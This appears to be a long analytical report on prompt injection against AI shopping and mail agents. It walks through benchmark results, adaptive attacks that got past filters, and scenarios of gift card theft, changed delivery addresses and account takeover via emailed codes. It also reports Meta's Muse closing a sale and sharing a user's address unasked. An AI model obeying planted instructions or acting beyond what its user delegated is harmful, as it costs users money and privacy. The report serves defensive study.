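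The second, more direct problem was a flaw that could have exposed the cloud computer on which Muse keeps a user's emails and files. An outside researcher reported it to Meta. Meta initially rated it at the third-highest of its five severity levels and was adding a clearer safety warning to the product, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.

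The most recent report, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 24 November 2026), describes a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's conversations with the assistant. The reported harm is again a loss of privacy.

### Deals that no attacker arranged

An agent can also commit its user to something unwanted when everyone involved is honest, as with Sebastian Heyneman's speaking slot at Davos, described earlier.

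A second case involved a sale instead of a purchase. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Robb told the Los Angeles Times in *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer his home address. Robb knew nothing about the deal when the buyer came to the building that evening, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!"

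Meta says Muse asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that the assistant treated the pickup as part of the job Robb had already given it. A user who asks an agent to handle a sale has allowed it to talk to buyers, but may still expect to approve the final deal.

The account comes from Robb and his screenshots, which do not show why Muse acted as it did. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation it had already received. Meta was investigating at the time and later contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong.

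In Robb's case, as in the attacks, the agent made a commitment in response to a stranger's messages. But this stranger only wanted a keyboard, and he asked for the address as any buyer would. The agent gave it to him. A filter that looked for malicious text would not have blocked his messages.

### Has anybody been robbed?

Banks' public warnings about AI shopping agents do not identify a victim. On 22 September 2026, six large banks published a joint paper on shopping by AI agents, which Finance.ua says warned of more fraud and more disputes over purchases. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* names NatWest and Bank of America among the six. The concerns it lists, all described as possibilities, include agents that type card details directly into websites, exceed the shopper's instructions or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

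Planted instructions exist outside researchers' tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines how common they are, what techniques they use and what their writers want. But finding such text on a website does not show that an agent obeyed it, let alone that somebody paid for an unwanted order.

Similarly, counting entries in incident databases as crimes can be misleading, because an entry may describe a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack on the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of harm caused by AI. Its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* covers Zenity's conference presentation. The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the harm as "realized, not just potential" because Atlas sent messages to WhatsApp contacts, but it also describes the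 event as a proof of concept.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because agents still place relatively few orders, so thieves have had few targets. Thefts could also be hard to recognise. A customer who found an unfamiliar gift card purchase on their bill might reasonably report a stolen card, and the shop's records might not reveal the mistake, because the order would have come from the customer's own logged-in session.

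## How often do agents obey?

The available rates come from simulations, because there are no confirmed thefts to count. They range from zero to nearly 90 per cent, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers built their tests.

### How a test is built

Researchers give the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill saved as a file. They plant an instruction where the agent will read it, perhaps in the bill. The agent works in a simulated bank, mailbox or shop whose tools respond like real ones but move no money. When it finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's payment went through.

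The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers usually also report utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests from 2024, pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting. Its simulated bank has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 cases. The researchers chose the tasks and goals, and every case contains an attack, so the average rate at which agents obey the attacker does not measure how often they would go wrong with ordinary email.

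A low attack success rate can mean that the agent resisted or that it wasn't capable enough to do what the attacker wanted. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's "workspace" tasks, which involve long documents, because the agents finished neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9 per cent of those cases.

### An attacker that revises its text

The planted text that comes with AgentDojo is fixed, so a defence can score well just by recognising it. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test agents against an adaptive attack, which changes in response to earlier failures.

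AutoDojo starts with texts from earlier research, tries each one on the agent and ranks them by number of successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, receives the ranking, suggests why some texts failed and writes a new one, which joins the ranking. After six rounds, AutoDojo reports the new text that succeeded most often.

The attacker is "black-box", meaning it learns only how many attempts succeeded. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic because a thief who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask for, so each text has to work with several different requests.

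The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for five models with no added defence. The last column uses AutoDojo's revised text and the others use AgentDojo's fixed text.

| Model | Action-open (24 cases) | Parameter-open (238) | Fully specified (127) | All 389 cases | All cases, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.5 | 63.9 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 34.7 |
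| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.8 | 25.2 | 13.4 | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Obedience varies widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both came out in 2025, but Gemini obeyed the fixed text in about half the cases and Claude in one of 389. After the revisions, Claude still obeyed in only seven.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models using a collection of 194,331 attacks that members of the public had written in an online game. Models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but size did not correlate with security, so choosing a bigger model is not a reliable way to get a safer one. The game covered many kinds of attack and scored one step of an agent's work at a time, so the results give little indication of how often an agent would complete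 a whole purchase.

On the three weakest models in the table, the revised text did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues explain that the fixed text is a blunt command, which works well on a model that readily follows commands. They also required AutoDojo to produce a new text even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide.

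Revising the planted text helped attackers most against filters. One filter, PIGuard, checks each sentence before the agent reads it and removes any that look like planted instructions. When PIGuard protected an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, it stopped the fixed text in every case, but the revised text succeeded in 28 per cent. In one run, the filter let the planted text through because nothing in it read like an instruction. The user had asked the agent to pay a December bill, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

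After two rounds of revision, AutoDojo's attack had a success rate of 26 per cent against the PIGuard filter, and twelve rounds raised it only to 30.8 per cent. The rate was lower, at 23.4 per cent, when AutoDojo also received the filter's scores and the reason for each failure, because the new texts became better at passing the filter but worse at steering the agent.

The study tested ten defences, including PIGuard. On GPT-4o-mini, the revised text succeeded in 40.4 and 46.8 per cent of cases against the two defences that warn the model about outside text, and in 15.4 to 49.4 per cent against the four filters. The other four defences restrict what the agent can do. They kept the success rate between zero and 7.7 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

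A planted instruction can also make an agent complete fewer of its users' tasks, even if the agent doesn't obey it. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2 per cent of the users' tasks without an attack and 61.4 per cent when the fixed text was present, even though it almost never followed the text's instructions. The two averages weight the tasks slightly differently, so the true drop is probably smaller.

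### Does a more precise request help?

Every model in the table except Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed more often the more the user left unspecified. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 21 of the 24 cases in which the request let outside content decide what action to take.

However, those 24 cases come from only four tasks, and one of them is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so it is unsurprising that the agent obeys the file. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledge that others might sort some differently. They give no margins of error, though they say they draw conclusions only from large gaps.

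The comparison was repeated on a second set of tests, AgentDyn, which has 12 action-open tasks. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 73.7 per cent of action-open cases, 58 per cent of parameter-open ones and 23.6 per cent of fully specified ones, the same order as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed more often in parameter-open cases (68.3 per cent) than in action-open ones (57 per cent), and least often when the request was fully specified (20.6 per cent). The evidence that precise requests are safer is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear that leaving the action open is worse than leaving only the details open.

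A precise request could help in at least two ways. It gives the model more to compare the planted text with, and it may also lead the agent to read less outside text. Ma and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation in a group of everyday tasks where the usual pattern disappeared. In those tasks, the agent went through similar steps and encountered similar amounts of planted text whatever the user asked.

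If that explanation is right, the instruction "order one pack of the 12-dollar plates" is safe largely because the agent has no reason to open the stranger's email. The same instruction would protect a user less if their agent read the whole mailbox anyway.

### Results from simulated shops

AutoDojo's shopping tests combine 20 user tasks with nine attacker goals, which makes 180 cases. Ma and colleagues ran them on only two models, both old by late 2026. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's goal in 28.9 per cent of cases with the fixed text and 40.6 per cent with the revised text. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 36.7 and 38.9 per cent.

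Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed seven of the 20 shopping tasks and Gemini completed three. Gemini did what the attacker wanted more than twice as often as it did what the user wanted. The attacker's goals may have been easier, since several of the users' tasks involved comparing ratings, finding discounts or returning earlier purchases.

Precise user requests were again safer. For fully specified shopping tasks, the rate never exceeded 15.3 per cent with any model, attack or defence. For action-open shopping it reached 77.8 per cent, but that was seven cases out of nine, all based on one task. In that task, the user says that their friend Alice seems to have sent an urgent email and asks the agent to check it and do what she wants.

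This is the closest match to the party request in AutoDojo, but nine cases on old models are far too few to give a reliable rate. The shopping figures also combine all nine attacker goals, so they don't show how often the agent bought something.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in the same simulated shop on agents running a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three automated attack methods that keep the user's task fixed and revise only the planted text had a success rate of at most 0.7 per cent in any set of tests. One of the three had succeeded in 67.8 per cent of AgentDojo cases on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, by a slightly different measure.

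The researchers' own attack system, ASPIRE, succeeded in 27 to 42 per cent of shopping tests against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, depending on which model ran the attack and how the agent was designed. When Gemini 3.7 Flash also ran the attack, three added defences lowered the success rate from 39.7 per cent to between 29 and 36 per cent.

ASPIRE searches for a range of attacks rather than refining one text. It first identifies which of the agent's tools bring in outside text and which can do harm. It then picks a harm, a place for the planted text and a general approach, and writes both the planted text and the user's request. It uses half of its search to look for new weaknesses and half to try successful attacks in new places or with new methods. A test counts as a success only if the harm occurs in the simulation and the record of the run links it to the planted text.

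ASPIRE can choose what the user types, which a real attacker can't do, so its rates are higher than a real attacker should expect. The near-zero rates could be too low, because an attack that fails with one fixed request might work with another that a real user could easily make. The results from He and colleagues show that Gemini 3.7 Flash still has many weaknesses, which cost between 23 cents and 2 dollars each to find. They do not show how often those weaknesses would matter in ordinary use.

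For attacks that involve adding to a cart, checking out or getting refunds, ASPIRE's rules also require that the user's request already permit that kind of step. A successful checkout attack would therefore change an order that the user had allowed in some form. It would not show that an agent starts shopping when the user has only asked for a summary of the mail.

He and colleagues give one rate for shopping, with no breakdown for carts, checkouts and refunds. They report that ASPIRE misused only seven of the 23 shop tools that change something, the lowest share in any of their seven settings. They attribute this to actions that depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent can't check out an empty cart, so an attacker has to get several steps right in a row.

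### What the AI companies count

AI companies test newer models than most academics do, but their percentages measure different things.

Anthropic tests browser agents by letting an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each simulated environment, and reports the share of all attempts that succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 8 per cent for the model on its own and 1.4 per cent with the company's improved safeguards. The second figure could mean that the attacker eventually succeeded in most environments, or that it succeeded repeatedly in a few.

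In its safety document for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests were in resistance to planted instructions. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

That result depends on safeguards outside the model. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) puts the rate at 3.7 per cent without "auto mode", which checks what Claude reads for planted instructions and reviews risky actions before they happen. The site is minor and repeats Anthropic's figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

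Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive but doesn't establish that the rate is zero. If attackers could break about 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about one time in 20. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and criminals may think of scenarios that it did not.

The security firm Gray Swan instead measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. According to thespacelab.tv, its test covers 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the attackers' success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent after one attempt and 2 per cent after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 20 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

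The type of software the agent operates can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Clicking through a shop's website is more like the second task than the first.

Other companies disclosed less in the spring of 2026, according to a VentureBeat comparison. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google did not publish how often its Gemini 3 models obeyed planted instructions, and Meta tested on 97 AgentDojo tasks. A score against known attacks may not hold for new ones. PIGuard, for example, blocked AgentDojo's fixed text every time until the wording changed.

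The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one in which an attack has worked on Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks. A single success would also be enough to support the claim, so users can learn very little from it about how often attacks are likely to succeed.

### One per cent, a hundred times

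Even if an attack rarely works, an attacker who tries many times is likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, 15 attempts give a 14 per cent chance and 500 give more than 99 per cent.

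Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one does not help predict the next. Published results suggest that this is a poor assumption over long series. Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

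The gap was also large for Opus 4.6 operating a computer. From a single-attempt success rate of 17.8 per cent, the formula predicts that an attack is almost certain to succeed within 20 attempts. VentureBeat reports that the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

This is probably because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who tries 100 times in one randomly chosen situation still has only a 1 per cent chance of success, because every attempt there has the same result. If every situation had a 1 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

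An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can do better than the formula predicts. The fixed text never got past PIGuard, so the formula predicts that it would fail however often the attacker repeated it, but revising the text raised the success rate to 28 per cent. Learning would be slower outside a simulation, because the attacker might have to wait for a payment or a parcel to find out what had worked. A user who noticed a series of odd emails could also disconnect the agent from the shop.

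A thief can send one email to 10,000 people instead of targeting one person 100 times. If it works on 1 per cent of them, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't independent, the successes can cluster. For example, an email might work on nearly everybody who uses a particular agent, then stop working on all of them when the company updates the agent.

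The 1 per cent would have to be a share of everyone on the list, including the many people who have no agent or have never connected one to a shop. But if 100 agents did each buy the 200-dollar gift card, the thief would have codes worth 20,000 dollars and would have paid only to send the emails.

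## What can the account holder lose?

In the party example, the account holder loses the price of a gift card. A planted instruction can cost them much less or much more, depending on how much of the order the agent completes and what it changes while doing so.

### Harm at each step of an order

The harm can begin with the search, if something on a page changes which product the agent picks. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5 to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. It chose the 15-pack in 10 per cent of runs. When the researchers added false bestseller badges to that product's picture and changed nothing else, it chose the 15-pack in 77 per cent of runs. When the page also showed a low customer rating, the figure was 23 per cent. A user who receives 15 cans instead of 12 loses very little and may never find out why the agent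 chose that pack.

An attacker might settle for having the agent add an unwanted item to the cart. The agent is less likely to ask for approval at that step, and the user may buy the item days later, when they pay for the weekly shopping without reading the whole list.

An attacker who sells the goods can profit without receiving them. A dishonest seller who gets agents to add a phone case to thousands of carts earns money from what look like ordinary sales, and some buyers will keep the case because returning it is too much trouble.

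Wang and colleagues tested this kind of steering with StakeBench, a set of attacks on agents in a simulated shop. They planted text in product reviews and ran two browser agents, Nanobrowser and Browser Use, each on two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reviews that pushed a particular product led the agent to buy it in 53 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the text, the agent and the model. In at least one version of the test, the user had told the agent it could buy something else if the reviews recommended it, and a seller would benefit from such a loose request.

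The attack worked much better when the attacker's product was in the category the user was shopping for. In one comparison, it succeeded in 71 to 79 per cent of those runs, and in 28 to 31 per cent of runs where the product came from another category.

For a thief who wants goods, the delivery address matters more than the item. A laptop that the agent orders without permission is no use to the thief if it arrives at the user's house. If the thief can change the address, they can steal any valuable order, including one the user wanted. The user may check the product and the price, find both correct, and approve an order that will go to the thief. This is why the changed address was the most serious part of Zenity's demonstration on Amazon. A new address can also stay in the account after the first order, and if the shop makes it the default, later parcels may go there too.

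Changing the payment method can make a loss harder to recover, though it doesn't usually enrich anyone by itself. ConsumerAffairs reports that the US Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because of the protection they offer. An agent that pays from a bank account instead may leave the user with less protection.

When the agent submits the order, the merchant charges the user's saved card. If the agent signs the user up for a subscription, the charges repeat. A small monthly fee is easy to miss on a statement, and it continues after the user disconnects the agent.

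The table sets out the main harms. The remedies are the usual ones and will vary with the shop and the country.

| Harm | Who gains | Would the user notice? | How can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted item left in the cart | Its seller, if the user later buys it | Only by reading the cart before paying | Remove it, or return it after purchase |
| Changed delivery address | Whoever collects the parcel | On the order page, or when nothing arrives | Correct it before dispatch, then delete the saved address |
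| Subscription | The seller | Perhaps only on a card statement | Cancel it and ask for a refund of past charges |
| Gift card | Whoever receives the code | On the receipt or statement | Ask the issuer to block it before anyone redeems it |
| Unwanted order sent to the user's home | The seller | When the parcel arrives, if not before | Cancel before dispatch, or return it |
| Account takeover | The attacker | From a security alert, or on being locked out | Recover the account, change the password and end all sessions |
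| Exposed address or order history | Whoever obtains the data | Possibly never | The user cannot make it private again |

The user may not notice an attack because the agent often still finishes the job it was given. In StakeBench, attacks that harmed the user succeeded in about half of the runs, but the agent failed the user's own task in fewer than one run in five. A user who only checks that their order has arrived would miss many of these attacks.

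### Gift cards and Unit 42's scenarios

Digital gift cards attract thieves because the code arrives by email, needs no delivery address and is easy to resell. Once somebody has redeemed the code, the issuer may have no balance left to freeze. The account holder's best option is then to dispute the charge, but they may not get the money back.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a gift card theft scenario. In it, an agent looks for discounts on a coupon site that an attacker controls. Text on the site leads the agent to add a 100-dollar digital gift card, addressed to the attacker, to the order. The user sees only a total price, assumes the extra amount is tax or fees, and approves the purchase.

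This case is hypothetical. Its authors reported experimenting with language models to help create their scenarios, but did not report running the attack against a shop. The attack depends on a poor approval screen. A screen that took its list of items directly from the shop would show the gift card, though a hurried user could still miss it.

In the other scenario, a planted instruction on a product page leads the agent to obtain a refund without sending anything back. The shop loses the money, and the account holder could be suspected of a false return they knew nothing about. This assumes that the shop lets an agent trigger a refund without checking for a parcel, which a careful shop would not allow.

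The choice of crimes is better supported than the details, because one author spent five and a half years on the cyber defence team of a large American retailer, where gift card fraud and returns fraud were among the most common techniques he saw. Thieves who already make money from these frauds have a clear reason to try them with shopping agents.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, also from March 2026, describes attempts to use text on live web pages, rather than in emails, to make agents buy a paid subscription, order running shoes, make a donation and send 5,000 dollars to an attacker's account. The article does not identify anyone who paid. Unauthorised transactions were not among the three most common aims Unit 42 found. The most common was making the AI produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, and the third most common accounted for 9.5 per cent.

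### The mailbox as the second check

An agent that can both read mail and shop creates a risk that neither permission creates alone. Shops often verify customers through their email, sending login codes, password reset links, and confirmations of orders and changed details. These emails help protect the account when a thief has the shop password but cannot read the mail. An agent with both permissions can pass both the password check and the email check, and so can anyone who controls the agent.

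*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) includes a test record in which a user asks an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash to buy a smart watch in a simulated shop. At checkout, the shop emails a one-time code to verify the account. The agent finds the code in the mailbox and enters it, verifying the account without the user doing anything. It also retrieves the user's passport number and bank account number, neither of which a person would need to buy a watch.

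The agent did nothing wrong by fetching the code. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the simulated shop, points out that a checkout's login request is a harmless outside instruction that the agent has to follow to finish its task. But the code was supposed to show that the account holder was present, and here it showed only that something could read their mail.

An attacker can use the same access to take over an account. SecurityWeek reports that in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, the attacker could start a sign-in or password reset, then have the agent watch Gmail for the code and pass it on. Accounts at shops that rely on emailed codes are presumably vulnerable too, although shops may run extra checks on sign-ins from new devices.

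The agent may also be able to change the password itself. Ma and colleagues include a password change among their simulated shopping agent's ordinary tasks, so the agent has a tool for it. An account takeover is worse than a single bad order because, even after the user disconnects the agent, the attacker can sign in directly and use the saved cards until the user recovers the account.

The mailbox is also where a user would normally discover an unwanted order. The simulated mail agent in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) can search, read, send, forward and delete messages, and one of its routine tasks is to delete old newsletters. An agent with such tools could also delete a receipt or a warning about a new address. This is an inference from the agent's tools, and no published test appears to have shown an agent buying something and then hiding the receipt.

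The account holder might not notice the purchase even if the agent leaves the receipt in the inbox, because people use mail agents partly to avoid reading every message. If the agent reports that it has sorted out the party supplies but doesn't mention the gift card, the receipt could sit unread for weeks.

Restricting the agent to reading mail would stop it from deleting a receipt, but not from reading a login code. A code from an app on the user's phone avoids that problem as long as the agent can't read the phone. Bank alerts can also reveal a purchase that doesn't show up in the mailbox. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, recommends turning on real-time alerts for the account the agent uses. He also suggests a dedicated account with a limited balance, which would cap the loss even if the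 user missed the alert.

### Losses without theft

An account holder can lose time and money even if nobody steals anything. In one StakeBench attack, a planted review led the agent to place three orders for an item the user wanted only once. The user would then have two items to return, perhaps at their own expense. The attack never worked with GPT-5, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it succeeded in 42 per cent of runs on one of the two agents tested and 75 per cent on the other.

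An attack can also stop a purchase the user wanted. Planted reviews led agents to remove or cancel an item in 56 to 97 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues count this as harm to the seller, but the user also goes without the item. In at least one version, the user had let the agent decide from the reviews whether to buy or cancel, so the attack again worked within a loose request.

Sorting out a mistaken purchase can take longer than an ordinary return because it may be unclear whether to contact the shop, the bank or the company that runs the agent. Customers do not know whom to contact if things go wrong, according to the banks' report covered in The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. ConsumerAffairs advises people to keep records of the agent's instructions, its spending limits and the approvals they gave, but someone who gave the instructions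 aloud may have little record of them.

A shop might also suspend the account. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce fraud* explains that, until recently, shops had good reason to treat automated behaviour as a sign of crime, since criminals use bots to break into accounts and test stolen cards. A run of odd orders and returns could look similar. If the account also holds store credit or digital purchases, the customer could lose more than the price of the goods. There appear to be no figures on how often shops suspend customers because of an agent.

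Privacy losses are the hardest to reverse. In another StakeBench test, the attacker tried to make the agent post the user's personal information in a public product review. GPT-5 never did so with either agent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 28 per cent of runs with one and 44 per cent with the other. An order history can reveal a medical condition, a new baby or when a household is usually away. Donald Kossmann of the payment dispute company Chargebacks911 says in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that an attacker could also learn the user's price sensitivity and when they make purchases. Such details would help someone write a more convincing email to the user or their agent.

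### Compared with card fraud and phishing

Customers may have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes, according to banks' warnings reported in KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. In ordinary card fraud, the cardholder can truthfully say that they had nothing to do with the purchase. The position is less clear when an agent has been misled, because the customer did authorise the agent. The shop or bank may also have less reason to suspect the order, since it comes from the customer's own account and may not show the unfamiliar device or address that can reveal a stolen card number.

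Ordinary card fraud is worse in one respect, because a thief with a card number can try it at any shop that accepts the card, whereas an agent can spend only where it has access and within any limits the user has set. A thief who wants cash from manipulating an agent therefore needs the agent to have access to a shop that sells something easy to resell, such as gift cards, or needs a way to change the delivery address.

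Phishing normally requires a person to believe a false message and hand over a password or a payment. When an agent reads the email, the user may never see it, and the attacker doesn't need the password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, a security filter may also rate the email as benign because it is harmless to a human reader. Advice to look out for suspicious links is of little use when only the agent reads the email.

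Much of the remaining risk is familiar. Visa warns that criminals design fake shops to deceive agents and collect payment data, an old fraud now aimed at software. IT Brew's *AI shoppers open the door to a world of uncertainty* (2025) reports that Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering organisation IEEE, has seen working demonstrations in which an agent picks the wrong product and sends the user's card details to the scammer. The scammer can then use them for ordinary card fraud. Ravelin, which sells fraud detection, also regards much of the fraud involving shopping agents as existing methods at greater speed or scale, but lists planted instructions among the new ones.

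Cancelling the card, the standard response to card fraud, leaves the agent connected and the shop account open, so the replacement card is at risk as soon as the user saves it there. The user also has to disconnect the agent, end all active sessions on the shop account, and check it for new addresses and subscriptions. They should then find and remove the email that led to the purchase, because the agent may read it again when the user reconnects it.

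## When may an agent act on what an email says?

A shopping agent sometimes has to act on what a sender wrote in an email. People reasonably ask agents to pay a bill that arrived by email, use a discount code from a friend, or buy the things their partner has listed. A rule against ever following instructions in an email would be simple, but too strict to allow these tasks.

### Information, requests and authority

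A sender can give the agent information and can ask for something. Authority to spend the user's money has to come from the user.

For example, a plumber emails to say that a repair cost 180 dollars and to ask for payment by Friday. The cost is information, and the rest is a request. The agent may pay only if the user has told it to pay the plumber. If the user only asked what was in their email, the agent should report the bill and leave it unpaid.

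Users can also authorise somebody else to make requests, for example by telling the agent to buy whatever their partner asks for this week, up to 50 dollars. The partner can then request purchases by email, but only within those limits. The permission doesn't extend to other people whose requests the partner forwards. Agents often miss this distinction, as in the test where a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one.

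Information in an email can do harm even when it isn't an instruction. If the user says "pay the plumber's bill", whoever wrote the bill decides how much the agent pays and to whom. A friend's discount code is much less dangerous, because the shop checks it and the user usually just pays full price if it is false. An agent therefore has good reason to be more careful with information that directs money, such as an account number or a delivery address, than with information that only helps it choose a product.

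### What the user has agreed to

Consent to a purchase covers more than the product. The table shows which details three requests specify, and which they leave the agent to take from the email or assume.

| Term of the purchase | "Order one pack of the 12-dollar plates" | "Buy the plates my partner wrote about" | "Sort out what we need for Saturday's party" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy | Yes | Yes | Left open |
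| Item | Stated | In the email | Left open |
| Quantity | One pack | In the email | Left open |
| Price limit | About 12 dollars | A normal price for plates, by assumption | Left open |
| Seller | The usual shop, by assumption | The usual shop, unless the email names another | Left open |
| Recipient and address | The user's home, by assumption | The user's home, by assumption | The user's home, by assumption |
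| Payment method | The usual card, by assumption | The usual card, by assumption | The usual card, by assumption |
| Time | Now, by assumption | Soon, by assumption | Before Saturday |

Ma and colleagues call the first request fully specified, the second parameter-open and the third action-open. In most cases, agents obey emailed instructions more often as requests become looser, but the table shows that even a precise order for plates leaves several terms unstated.

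Those terms matter because an attacker can change them. A user who doesn't mention an address has agreed only to delivery at home. If somebody has changed the saved address, an agent that accepts it without checking could send the plates to a thief while following the request exactly.

A user's instructions may also leave limits on price and time unstated. Someone who asks for 12-dollar plates would probably accept 14 dollars but not 40, though few people say how much more they would pay. Permission to shop for Saturday's party shouldn't let the agent act on an email that arrives the following Tuesday.

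### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, text returned by a tool has no authority by default. This would include a fetched email. The model should treat any instructions in such text as information, unless the user has delegated authority to the source. Users can delegate authority without saying so, as when a programmer asks a coding agent for a new feature and normally expects it to follow the instruction files in the project.

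OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow low-risk instructions that the user clearly intended. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumptions prominently. An agent following this policy would probably order the plates for the party and ask about the gift card.

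The model should also consider how far to trust a source, and how much the user knows about and controls its contents. OpenAI ranks an instruction file in the current project above a stray file in a downloads folder, and says a random web page deserves no trust. A mailbox is hard to place on this scale because it belongs to the user, but anyone can send text to it.

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. Its own system messages rank highest, followed by instructions from the developer, the user and finally tool results. The user's instructions therefore outrank those in an email, but an email from a partner ranks no higher than one from a stranger, because both arrive through the mail tool.

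*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, mostly describes factors and priorities to weigh rather than rules. It uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Someone who merely emails the user is not a principal. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

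In Anthropic's terms, the partner's email is evidence of what the party needs, and the agent buys the plates because of the user's request. In OpenAI's terms, the user may have given the partner's email some authority. The two accounts would probably lead to the same purchases, and under both the model has the difficult task of working out what the user meant by a loose request.

Both policies describe the companies' aims, and their products may not behave as described. OpenAI says in its policy that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

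### Why the same request can be right or wrong

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian approach the problem through contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may be shared with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

The theory describes each transfer by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the condition that permits it, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. For the gift card, the sender is a stranger, the receiver is whoever gets the code, the person concerned is the user, who pays for it, and the action is a purchase. The permitting condition is the user's delegation, which doesn't cover this purchase. For the plates, the sender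 is different, the goods go to the user's own home, and the purchase falls within what the user delegated.

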